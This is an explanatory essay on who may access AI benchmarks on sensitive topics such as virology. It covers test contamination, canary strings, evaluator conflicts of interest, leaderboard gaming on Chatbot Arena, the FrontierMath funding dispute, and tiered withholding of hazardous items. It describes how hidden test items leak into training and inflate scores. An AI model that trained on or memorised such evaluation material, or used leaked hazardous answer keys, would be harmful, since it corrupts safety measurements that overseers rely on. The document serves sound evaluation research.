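# Who may use independent AI benchmarks on sensitive topics: access, validity and the prevention of misuse

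## What these benchmarks are and why access to them is a problem

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI models. Developers, the companies or groups that train the models, advertise a new model's scores when they release it. Regulators have begun to use the scores too. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 110 studies by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, notes that the European Union's AI Act gives benchmarks a part in deciding which general-purpose models carry systemic risk.

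Many benchmarks cover harmless subjects such as school mathematics, and their makers publish everything online. Some tests are too dangerous to publish. To find out whether a model could help someone grow a dangerous virus, a researcher has to ask it about growing one, and a file of such questions with correct answers would be useful to anyone trying to do so. Yet someone outside the company that made the model has to be able to use the test, or the public has only the company's word for what the model can do.

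### What a benchmark consists of

In an invented benchmark on first aid, one test item is: "A cyclist has hit her head, seems fine, and an hour later starts vomiting. What should her friend do?" A test item is one question or task, together with whatever is needed to pose it. The answer key contains the correct answers or the grading instructions, and its entry for this item is "get emergency medical care now". A scoring rule determines whether a reply matches the key (for example, whether "see a doctor tomorrow" earns half a point) and combines several hundred such marks into one number, perhaps the percentage correct.

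A benchmark's content is its items, answer key and scoring procedure. Its design is the account of what it measures and the evidence that the scores measure it. For the first-aid test, the design would define the target as safe advice to untrained bystanders, which is narrower than medical knowledge, and would include a study comparing the scores with paramedics' opinions of the same models. Truong, Wang and colleagues draw this distinction in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* to argue for private content and public design.

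The distinction between content and design is useful because the maker can share them separately. For example, it can publish the paramedics' study without publishing any questions. But the distinction is not always clear. Truong and colleagues count even the formula that combines the marks as content, because a developer who knows the formula can tune a model to it. An outsider who doubts that the items measure safe advice will also eventually want to see some of them.

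### What makes a topic sensitive

A topic is sensitive when test items could help someone do harm, when the law restricts them, or when they concern people at risk.

Knowledge that could enable serious harm is the most discussed case. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety built the Virology Capabilities Test, which consists of questions about laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. A harmless question of the same kind would be what to check first when sourdough stops rising after a change of flour. Someone who can answer such questions about a virus can help a vaccine researcher or an attacker. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* therefore describes the skill as "inherently dual-use". Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's 2025 model o3 reached 43.8%. SecureBio, whose public dashboard covers models from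 nine companies, now reports that frontier models have passed its human-expert baselines. The experts' low score also matters for access, because it means the answer key contains solutions that most trained people could not supply.

The answer key to a benchmark on a sensitive topic is an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread could enable harm. Bostrom (2011) defined the term in *Information Hazards* and added that published facts can become more dangerous when somebody draws attention to them, because attackers often don't know where to look. A benchmark maker who gathers three hundred facts relevant to weapons from scattered journals into one file has done part of an attacker's search.

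Other material is illegal or distressing to hold. A developer may need to know whether its model recognises images of child sexual abuse, but an evaluator cannot simply collect such images and send them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises certain customers that the company will keep none of their data, except for flagged images of this kind, which it retains for manual review and reporting because the law requires it to report them. Legal limits also apply to items that would help nobody do harm. A benchmark's maker cannot legally publish a doctor's note about a named patient's sore knee, for example. Truong and colleagues report that HELM, a Stanford benchmark that otherwise publishes nearly everything, withholds some medical items for this reason. Graphic threats and accounts of self-harm can also harm the people who must read and grade them.

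Contested and personal subjects, such as elections and mental health, raise different problems. A benchmark's maker can look up the answer to "What do I need to bring to the polling station?", but no answer to "Which party has the fairer tax plan?" would satisfy all sides, so the maker must decide what a balanced reply looks like. The European Commission's *AI benchmarking* (2025), a summary of the review by Eriksson and colleagues, warns that concepts such as fairness and bias lack a clear and stable ground truth, so a benchmark for them may give a false sense of certainty. Secrecy does more harm here than in virology, because a reader who suspects a slant needs to see the grading instructions. A mental health test may still need some secrecy if its items draw on messages that real people sent to a helpline, because those people have a claim to privacy.

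### Who takes part

A benchmark's maker writes the questions and the answer key. The benchmark is independent when its maker neither builds the models tested nor depends on their results. The evaluator runs the test and reports the result, though some organizations, such as SecureBio, both make and run benchmarks. A hosting platform stores the files or supplies the computers. The public, including customers, journalists and legislators, has to decide whether to believe the score, usually without having seen any of the questions.

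Government institutes can fill several of these roles. In the *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, run by the American standards agency NIST, developers volunteer their models and the agency tests them on data the developers cannot access. Many countries also have institutes devoted to AI safety or security, and a group of them founded an international network in November 2024. The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, focuses on the science behind evaluations (NAAIMES, 2026).

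*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that involved nearly all of these parties. Google DeepMind was the developer. MLCommons, an industry and research consortium, supplied private items from its safety benchmark AILuminate and joined the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute in the evaluation. Singapore's AI safety institute supplied its own private questions, meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. The test ran on Google's cloud, inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory the machine's owner cannot read. The roles overlapped, as they often do. Google trained the model and owned the computers, and half of the paper's thirty authors work there.

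### Why an ordinary test gives the questions away

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model behaves. An evaluator can download the weights, run the model on a private computer and keep the questions private. The developers of most leading models do not publish the weights, so outsiders use these closed models through an API, an interface that connects other companies' software to the model.

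The evaluator's program sends each item over the internet to the developer's servers. Encryption protects the item on the way, but the server has to decrypt it before the model can process it, and the company may log both the item and the model's reply. By the end of the test, the company has received every item in plain text. The evaluator doesn't have to send the answer key unless they also use one of the company's models to grade the replies.

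Sending benchmark questions to a model through an API exposes them in a way that school examinations do not. Truong and colleagues draw the contrast with the SAT, the American university entrance test, whose owner also keeps live questions secret. A candidate sees the paper once and forgets most of it, while each API call transmits the complete question in a form that a computer can store and a later model can train on.

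What happens to the items afterwards depends on the company's promises. OpenAI does not train on API data unless the customer opts in, but by default it keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse. Customers can ask OpenAI to approve an arrangement without retention. Even then, OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw particular models from the arrangement, on notice, and in some cases to keep and read content that its classifiers flag as a possible breach of its rules. This is awkward for a benchmark on a dangerous subject, because such classifiers look for questions about pathogens or cyberattacks.

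Anthropic's data retention rules are stricter for its strongest models. Since June 9, 2026, it has kept all prompts to these models, and their replies, for 30 days on every platform, according to *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Anthropic's *API and data retention* promises that the company will never train on retained data without permission. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, still declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because the retention rule would have applied to its private questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Anthropic has since started to introduce an alternative, described in its *Covered Models*, that lets eligible organisations keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control.

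It is hard to judge how much danger remains after such promises. Google DeepMind (2026) acknowledges that a model that can "peek" at the questions gets an inflated score, but says that contracts and no-logging rules have long kept outsiders' prompts confidential. Google has an interest in making the second claim, though Trask and colleagues, who include outside evaluators, repeat it. They worry that evaluators have to take the promise on trust, and that even an honest company can accidentally leak data into a training run. Asking for the model's weights seldom helps, because they are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received a frontier model's weights in readable form to protect a benchmark. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues more generally that both sides have something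 to protect, and that existing methods serve evaluators especially badly.

### How an access arrangement can fail

An access arrangement fails if test items, or close copies of them, end up in a model's training data. This is called contamination, and it can greatly inflate scores. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models, which are models that haven't yet had the training that turns them into assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a question, let it keep writing after its answer, and counted how many other items from the same test it reproduced with their answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and in one case it even copied a typing error. When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and it dropped from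 first of the four models to last. This penalty is harsh, because a model may be able to solve a problem that it has also memorised. The test sets were also public, so the results show how thoroughly a model can memorise a test in its training data, but not how often private tests leak.

The harm from contamination depends on what the test is for. On a test of dangerous knowledge, contamination makes a model look more capable than it is, so the developer may add safeguards the model did not need. Contamination makes a model look safer than it is when the test measures how a chatbot treats a suicidal user.

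Makers commonly take two precautions. One is a held-out set of test items, which the maker shares with no outside party and uses to check scores on the shared items. SecureBio keeps such sets and regularly compares scores on the two, since a model that does much better on the shared items has probably seen them. The other is a canary string, a unique piece of text placed in the test files so that developers can find copies and filter them out of training data. The makers of BIG-bench, a large collaborative benchmark, pioneered this method in 2022. It works only if developers look for the string. *Reasons to care about canary strings* records that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can both reproduce the BIG-bench string, and a commenter there with direct knowledge of Gemini explains that Google filters out the text of benchmark questions instead. A model that can reproduce the string was trained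 on documents containing it, but these may have been blog posts about the benchmark.

An arrangement also fails if someone misuses the items, whether that person stole the file or was allowed to open it. SecureBio withholds the solutions to its private tests from the companies whose models it examines, and aims for procedures that prevent harmful misuse even if a company breaks its contract. Test results need careful handling too. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, warns in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* that reports on biological evaluations may raise awareness of how to misuse AI and so increase the risk they were meant to study.

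Keeping a benchmark secret may prevent outsiders from checking its results. If only the maker has seen the items, nobody else can find a wrong answer in the key or notice that a "biology" test mostly covers terminology. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) weighs this loss against the protection that closed benchmarks give, and adds that developers can still test many versions of a model in private and announce the best score. Makers could instead give some outsiders conditional access, but *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of which biological requests a model should refuse, argues that there is little guidance on access for verified researchers and that most policies assume material is either public or private.

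Fixing one of these failures can cause another. Suppose a university group writes 200 questions about tracing faults in a hazardous laboratory technique and shares them with a dozen outside laboratories. A new model scores suspiciously well, and the group concludes that the questions have leaked. It writes 200 new ones, shows them to nobody, and publishes only a single percentage for each model. Developers and thieves can no longer easily get the questions, but 30 answers in the new key are wrong and no outsider can notice. A model that answers every question correctly therefore scores 85%, and a government institute whose threshold for concern is 90% lets it pass. After the mistake is discovered, the group sends the questions and key to forty specialists, who find all 30 errors within a week. But one of them pastes some items, with their answers, into a commercial chatbot to check whether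 the wording is clear, so those items may have leaked too.

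## The case for independent makers, and the case against

A company that writes its own hazardous questions and tests its own model on them never has to send them to anyone. The questions don't pass through another firm's logs, and no outside specialist can paste one into a chatbot. Developers do test their models this way, and it is probably the best arrangement for keeping the questions secret, but the company also has a stake in the score.

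### Conflict of interest, and what developers know

Whoever makes a benchmark takes dozens of small decisions that affect the result. Suppose a company wants to know whether its model can talk a beginner through a ten-step laboratory procedure. If the scoring rule gives credit only for getting all ten steps right, a model that gets nine right scores zero and looks harmless. The rule sounds rigorous, and the company hasn't lied. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues find that companies testing their own models have a conflict of interest in writing the test, running it and interpreting the score. They think this is most worrying when governments base rules on the results. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told a workshop that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's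 *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*.

Developers can answer that they are better than anyone else at getting their models to show what they can do. A model may fail at a task when a tester asks plainly, then succeed with a better prompt, a search tool or some extra training. Evaluators call drawing out such abilities elicitation. The developer's engineers know which methods work, and they have versions of the model without safeguards. Outside auditors typically have only the public API, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, so they may conclude that a model cannot do something dangerous when it can, which on a hazardous subject is a worse mistake than overestimating the model.

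This is a good argument for letting developers help run a test, but a weaker one for letting them write it. A company can apply all its skill to questions that somebody else wrote, or it can give outsiders better access. SecureBio asks developers for versions of a model without safety filters or safety training, and says in its public report if the access was too poor to judge the model properly. This division of labour is harder for some tests. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that working out by hand how to elicit an ability may take many rounds with one particular model, in which case the test's maker needs as much access as the evaluator.

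The companies have moved some way towards granting that access. In September 2026 leaders of frontier developers backed "embedded" evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomes the promise but warns that it may achieve little if evaluators get too few resources or their findings have little influence on decisions. The companies' own account of outside testing was more guarded a year earlier. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) says that outside assessments can confirm a developer's evaluations and add independent methods, "where appropriate". If the developer decides when an outside assessment is appropriate, the assessment can do little about the developer's conflict of interest.

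### One test for every company

If one company reports 40% on its own biology test and another reports 60% on a different one, nobody can tell which model knows more. An outside maker can put the same questions to both models, as SecureBio's dashboard does. A developer could not do this with its internal test, because competitors would be very unlikely to share their unreleased models with it.

Asking every model the same questions doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. One model may do badly because the evaluator's software suits it poorly, and developers may tune their models to any widely watched test. An evaluator can address the software problem by publishing two scores, one under standard conditions and one with each developer's preferred set-up, but tuning is harder to prevent.

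A shared test could also reduce the amount of dangerous material. If five companies each hire virologists to write 300 questions with solutions, there will be 1,500 solutions in five places, each with its own staff and security. A shared test would need only 300 solutions, kept in one place.

But if every company relies on a single test, a leak takes away their measure all at once, and if the test's makers have misunderstood the danger, they misjudge every model in the same direction. Thurnherr and colleagues value replication by several independent groups for this kind of reason. Developers also want tests they can run every week during training, so they may keep writing their own, in which case the shared test only adds a sixth hazardous file. There is a saving only if companies use the outside test instead of their own, and nobody seems to have measured whether they do. Two or three independent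 tests, each serving many companies, would keep much of the saving and still let one group notice another's mistakes.

### Specialists and state secrets

A virology benchmark needs questions that virologists would respect, and most virologists do not work for AI companies. This favours organisations that specialise in a subject. This argument is weaker than the one from conflict of interest, though, because a company can hire virologists. Thurnherr and colleagues also note that much of the expertise and data for building these tests is already in the private sector.

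Governments may know, through their intelligence agencies, what attackers have tried and where they got stuck. An outside maker without that knowledge could spend a year measuring a skill that every attacker already has. Thurnherr and colleagues write that developing tests on a large scale with classified material is difficult for private firms, and impossible with the most sensitive material. They prefer government institutes where secrecy and independence matter most, because these institutes can use such material and do not depend on AI companies. Relying on government institutes takes public money and leaves fewer outside makers than grants would support.

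The same researchers warn against exaggerating the need for clearance. Many biological tests can measure abilities that are not secret, such as explaining a method or finding out why an experiment failed, and makers can develop these tests without classified data. The Virology Capabilities Test is based on that kind of troubleshooting. Where secrets do matter, a government can hire outside specialists and write the test with them, though this takes a good deal of coordination. It could also check an independent benchmark against what it knows and tell the makers only that a topic deserves more questions, although even that hint may reveal something.

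### Who pays the independents

The most damaging objection is that independent makers are often not very independent. Testing an unreleased model requires the developer's permission, and an organisation that depends on testing for its income needs developers to invite it again. Thurnherr and colleagues acknowledge that this gives outsiders a reason to produce favourable results. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, overstates the problem when it says that safety claims still rely entirely on the companies' own evaluations or on vendors the companies choose. Government institutes also test models, and anybody can question a public chatbot. But a developer that chooses its own vendor can pick a lenient one without having to ask for leniency.

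The Federation proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that frontier companies pay into a common fund, because philanthropic money has been unpredictable and too small. No single company could then punish a harsh report by withdrawing its fee. However, the plan would have the Frontier Model Forum start the fund, and the Forum's members are the companies being tested. If they all disliked the results, they could still withdraw funding from the whole field, unless a law or a long contract fixed their contributions.

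Philanthropy doesn't remove the problem either, according to the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he traced the money and careers behind the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators. He found billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities, charities that fund evaluators, and staff who move between all of them. For example, the head of one member organisation had been a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, then worked for a philanthropic adviser in the same circle. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel about a similar arrangement in oil or tobacco.

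He has documented ties but has not shown that any evaluator slanted a result. He concedes that he is not measuring individual intentions, and argues that public trust is at stake whatever those intentions are. That narrower point is hard to rebut, because readers of a score on a secret test cannot check the questions and have little to go on except who wrote them. Similar doubts have reached the general press. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026), a report for the American broadcaster NPR, says that questions abound about both the science and the independence of the field.

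### What independence requires in practice

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 is a standard and checklist of minimum conditions for outside evaluations. Transluce's *Governance* dates it to December 4, 2025. Transluce, itself an evaluator, founded the forum and chairs it. Under AEF-1, the developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any stake that the developer's competitors own.

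SecureBio helped write AEF-1 and has published its rules for applying the standard. It sometimes asks companies to cover the cost of an assessment and sometimes accepts no payment, and it discloses which in every public report. It never accepts payment that depends on the result. It chooses its own methods and keeps control of the analysis and writing.

SecureBio's rules on publication are the most detailed. The developer sees the report in advance and may point out confidential business information, which SecureBio then removes. The developer has no authority to remove a poor result. SecureBio also withholds information that could help someone do harm, and states whether the missing passages affect its conclusions. Where it considers disclosure appropriate, it publishes its own report or statement beside the company's, so that the company cannot quote a finding out of context. It corrects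 errors publicly. Readers must still trust SecureBio's judgment about when disclosure is appropriate and about what to cut, since they cannot see the missing passages.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, a detailed and hostile critique published a few days ago, Bak-Coleman (2026) complains that AEF-1's 19 pages ignore the large literature on conflicts of interest in fields such as medicine. His best example is employment. Evaluators must state whether any of their staff on the project "simultaneously" work for the developer or a direct competitor, so someone who left the company last month, or hopes to join it next month, can truthfully answer no. The science journal PNAS, by comparison, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

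According to Bak-Coleman, the evaluation organisation METR assessed Anthropic while one of its evaluators was discussing a job there, yet answered "No" on the checklist's item about simultaneous employment. His source is METR's own report, so METR seems to have disclosed more than the checklist required. He also reports that the checklist in another METR report, which covered OpenAI among others, did not mention that a contributor had recently left OpenAI.

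A second gap is that AEF-1 forbids control by the company under test but does not expressly forbid control by a rival, which might benefit from a harsh report. In November 2026, OpenAI announced the research company Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could continue as an assessor. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

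Most of these gaps look easy to close. Requiring staff to disclose their past four years of employment excludes nobody, which matters because many of the people who can test a frontier model learned how while working for a developer. For closer ties, one precedent is the panels that write guidelines for American heart specialists. Panel members with a relevant tie to a company may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations it affects. A benchmark maker could similarly let a former OpenAI consultant write questions, but not mark OpenAI's models or set the score that counts as dangerous.

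Disclosure does little to address evaluators' dependence on future access, because an evaluator who fears losing the next invitation has no contract or shareholding to declare. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than a hundred signatories, calls for protection against retaliation, including lawsuits, and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. It also calls for evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with frontier companies. The letter is not binding, and it asks for such conditions to be codified and enforced. Policymakers have begun to study the matter, for instance in the workshop behind the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*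 (2026) warns that badly designed rules could do more to protect AI companies than people.

### When outside benchmarks went wrong

Chatbot Arena began as an academic project and became the best-known ranking of chatbots. A visitor types a request, sees replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method in which the difference between two competitors' scores predicts how often one beats the other. No developer owned the test or wrote its questions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless found that some developers had large advantages.

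"The Leaderboard Illusion" examined records of two million votes on Chatbot Arena and found that a few companies could test many versions of a model in private and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. This gives a company an advantage even if all the versions are equally good. Each score is partly luck because only a limited number of people vote, so the best of several scores is on average higher than the model's true strength. If luck moves each score by a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 identical models will on average score about 20 points too high.

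Singh and colleagues tried this on the real Arena. They submitted the same model twice under different names and received scores of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. The margins of error overlapped, as expected for identical models, but a company that could discard the lower score would have ranked higher without improving its model. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. The gain from many attempts is less certain. The paper's simulation gives about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another, and the researchers could not see the scores of Meta's 27 versions.

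Private testing also gave companies data. Each vote sends the visitor's request to the developer's servers. The researchers estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all requests, while 83 models with public weights together received about 30%. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a small model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test resembling the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the added data brought little benefit on other tasks.

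Several of these researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the Arena and began the inquiry because one of its models seemed to get too few votes. They disclose this, and the experiment with identical models doesn't depend on anyone's good faith. The Arena's organisers rejected the charge of unfairness and said they invited every developer to submit more models. That would equalise the opportunity but leave the scores inflated. It would be better to adopt the paper's proposal of a public limit on private versions, perhaps three at a time, and permanent publication of every score. The same rule should apply to tests of dangerous knowledge, where a developer would be tempted to publish its lowest score.

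The dispute over FrontierMath concerned money and access more directly. Epoch AI, a research institute, built the benchmark from several hundred unpublished mathematics problems. The subject is harmless, but Epoch kept the problems private, as the maker of a hazardous test would. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25% of them, while earlier models had solved about 2%. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had funded the work, and it had not told all the mathematicians who wrote the problems.

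In January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, wrote on the forum LessWrong that the contract had barred Epoch from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3, and he called the lack of openness a mistake. OpenAI also had most of the problems and their solutions, apart from a held-out set, under a verbal agreement not to train on them. No public evidence shows that OpenAI broke the agreement, but other developers were competing on a test for which OpenAI had most of the answers, and the public did not know this.

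When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10% of the problems. This lower score does not prove cheating, because OpenAI had used a different version of the model, more computing power and an earlier set of problems. The two results illustrate both sides of the argument about who should run a test. OpenAI got better performance from its model, while Epoch showed customers how the version they could buy performed.

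SecureBio's present rules would have required disclosure of such funding in every public report, and they bar companies from having the solutions to its private tests. But these rules would not have ensured that the mathematicians knew in time, because they wrote their problems before there was any report. Contributors to a hazardous benchmark have a stronger claim to know. A virologist might happily write questions for a charity but refuse if an AI company will hold the answers.

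Some graders have a commercial interest even when no developer funds their test. Companies such as Scale AI sell developers expert-written answers for training models, and also publish rankings of models based on private questions. Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, point out that OpenAI and Cohere were customers of Scale AI while it graded their models. A grader in that position might deliberately favour a client, but Bansal and Maini were more interested in what happens if everyone is honest and the same experts write the training answers and mark the test.

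They simulated two such companies, with OpenAI's GPT-4o standing in for the experts at one and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for those at the other. Each model wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a copy of the same small model on each set. GPT-4o and Claude then both judged the two copies' replies to 805 new requests. GPT-4o was almost evenly split, preferring the copy trained on its own answers 407 times and the other 396 times. Claude preferred the copy trained on its own answers by 489 to 314. In ranking points, the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers led by 7 when GPT-4o judged and trailed by 81 when Claude did.

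Bansal and Maini calculate a bias of about 13% for GPT-4o and 11% for Claude, but both figures come from the same gap of 93 votes. The experiment shows that each judge rated the model it had helped train more favourably than the other judge did, but not which judge was unfair. Claude may have judged well if the model it had helped train really was better. AI models also tend to recognise and favour their own writing, perhaps more than human experts do, and Bansal and Maini say they do not see the effect in Scale AI's current rankings. Their work is best read as a warning about a plausible risk. That risk may be greater on hazardous subjects, where so few people are qualified that a company could easily hire the same virologists for both training and testing. Bansal and Maini recommend that graders declare their financial ties and that different organisations do the training and the testing.

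### A public test of civic information

Independence is easier when the questions are safe to publish and the product is already on sale. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, is building a test of what chatbots tell people about public life. Its staff asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks, and for the first report they marked the answers to 22 of those questions by hand. The subjects ranged from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact scores the answers on accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, how current the information is, consistency from day to day, and "civic responsibility", which includes balance on contested questions.

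Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* found that many answers were accurate and that no model repeated the central false claims behind the more sensitive questions. Some answers presented outdated rules as current, and several gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom where England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have different rules. This last mistake could lead someone to miss out on a benefit, and a test maker in California might well not have thought to look for it. The argument from specialist knowledge is therefore stronger here than it was for virology.

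Full Fact needs no developer's permission to question a public chatbot, so a company cannot easily punish it by denying it access next time. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* promises to publish the results in full, and the first report's appendix contains the questions and the model answers. A reader who thinks the answer on asylum support is slanted can quote it and object. Developers can also read the appendix and could correct those 22 answers without improving anything else, so Full Fact will need new questions for later scores to mean much.

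## What to publish and what to withhold

Publishing a benchmark's test items may help somebody do harm, and it lets developers train on them. Writers on disclosure often treat these two reasons for secrecy as one. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), for example, warns that releasing exact prompts may make misuse easier and may also make it harder to show that a model never trained on them. It recommends addressing both problems by publishing overall results and giving the details only to affected organisations and authorised reviewers.

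Preventing gaming and preventing harm require different restrictions on who sees a benchmark's items. An unpublished algebra problem is harmless, but it becomes useless as a test once a model has trained on it. Its maker has to hide it from developers, but can show it to any outsider who will not pass it on and can publish it after retiring it. A working recipe for a poison is dangerous even if no model ever sees it, and it stays dangerous after the test is retired. Its maker may let a careful developer hold it but must keep it from the public. Publishing even a small part of a dangerous test is also riskier, because one recipe out of 300 may be all an attacker needs, while publishing a tenth of an algebra test gives away only that tenth.

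### Grading each part of an item for harm

The parts of a single test item can differ in how dangerous they are. Suppose a museum wants to know whether chatbots would help burglars, and one item is the question "How could someone get in at night without setting off the alarm?" The question reveals nothing useful, but the answer, that the sensor on the side door has been broken since March, is what a burglar needs. The grading notes may be worse than the answer. If the skylight earns half a point and the loading bay earns none because a guard sits there, a burglar can learn which plans fail. Nobody can know in advance how dangerous the models' replies will be. A poor reply is harmless, a good one repeats the answer, and a very good one may describe a way in that the museum had overlooked.

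The wording of a test item can change which part of it is dangerous. The question "Why does the side door's sensor never go off?" already contains the secret. A multiple-choice version of the original question does too, because one of its four options is the right answer. The maker should therefore rate the danger of the question, the answer, the grading notes and the replies separately, and treat each reply as at least as dangerous as the answer until someone has read it.

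For biology, *BioTIER* offers a scale. It sorts its 542 prompts into three sets according to the information they ask for:

- *Catastrophe Avoidance* has 249 prompts on a narrow band of topics that could contribute to a catastrophe. Models should refuse them for everybody except specially vetted researchers who are testing the safeguards.
- *Biomedical DURC* has 149 prompts. The initials stand for "dual-use research of concern", meaning legitimate research that somebody could misuse. Models should answer these for verified scientists whose institutions supervise them.
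- *Related Biology* has 144 harmless prompts, which models should answer for everyone. Ten of its 24 themes lie deliberately close to the dangerous ones, to mark where the boundary runs.

Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the prompts, and each prompt needed unanimous approval after three rounds of review. The scale covers only prompts, but a benchmark maker can apply its three levels to the other parts of an item. SecureBio already treats questions as less dangerous than answers. Its paper prints nine of the prompts in full, including three from the most dangerous set.

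*BioTIER* also avoids creating the most dangerous document, an answer key, because it records only whether a model refused or gave a substantive reply. Its score therefore does not show whether the replies were correct. Whoever runs such a test still needs a plan for storing the replies. SecureBio put the 398 riskier prompts to 52 models ten times each, which produced about 207,000 replies, and the most permissive model refused only 5.6% of the time.

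Even a benchmark's results can be too sensitive to publish in full. For the four models that refused most reliably, a single theme accounted for 42 to 45% of the dangerous prompts they answered, and most of the 52 models answered every prompt on that theme. SecureBio published these figures and its full list of themes, but replaced this theme's name with a code. This discloses the weakness without showing attackers which theme to ask about. Developers need the name to fix the weakness, so a benchmark maker should send it to them privately.

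Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an example of withholding part of a marking list. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to plan, on paper, how to make a dangerous virus, each with the help of one of two AI models. A consultancy and outside specialists drew up a list of 14 points for marking the plans, leaving out several key points so that the list would not help an attacker. This makes the scores harder to interpret, because a plan could do well on the 14 points and still lack something essential. The omission probably made little difference to the overall finding, since 17 of the 20 plans scored zero even on the shortened list. But one plan scored 56, and outsiders cannot tell how it would have done on the full list.

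### Levels with safeguards attached

A grade is useful only if it determines how people handle the material. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels for newly created data about pathogens, with safeguards for each. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and needs no restriction. Level 1 covers data from which an AI model could learn the general patterns of virus genomes. Level 2 covers data on traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, and level 3 covers data on traits such as transmissibility in viruses likely to infect people. Level 4 covers data on changes that make a potential pandemic virus worse than its known natural forms.

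The safeguards accumulate. From level 1, whoever holds the data logs each access and limits how much one user can download. Level 2 adds proof of identity and physical security keys. At levels 3 and 4, researchers bring their programs to the data instead of taking copies away, and the guarded computing environment releases only results that have passed a check. (Which people should qualify for which level is a separate question.)

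The proposal concerns data for training biological AI models, so it applies to benchmarks only by analogy. A few hundred test items would teach a model far less than a large collection of virus measurements, and their main danger is that a person might read them. But the approach suits benchmarks well, because it leaves most material open and restricts the rest according to what it would enable. Bloomfield and colleagues also want a neutral body to make the rules, with deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal. Benchmarks need something similar, because a maker that rates the danger of its own items can escape criticism by calling them all dangerous.

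Nobody has yet shown that these levels correspond to real danger, and Bloomfield and colleagues describe them as hypotheses to test. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed the framework, but according to the paper, they endorsed only data controls in general.

Withholding material also achieves little if people can easily get it elsewhere. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect people. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that other researchers later trained the model on data from 110 such viruses and gave it a modest version of an ability that the omission should have prevented. A grader should therefore ask what an item adds to what an attacker could already find.

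Freely downloadable models have changed how much an attacker would gain from a leaked answer key. Reflection AI gave 13 of them a SecureBio test on laboratory work with human pathogens, and they answered between 48% and 61% of the questions correctly, compared with a reference score of 31% for human experts. An attacker with such a model can already get many of the right answers, mixed with wrong ones, and a leaked answer key would show which ones are right.

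### Publishing substitute questions

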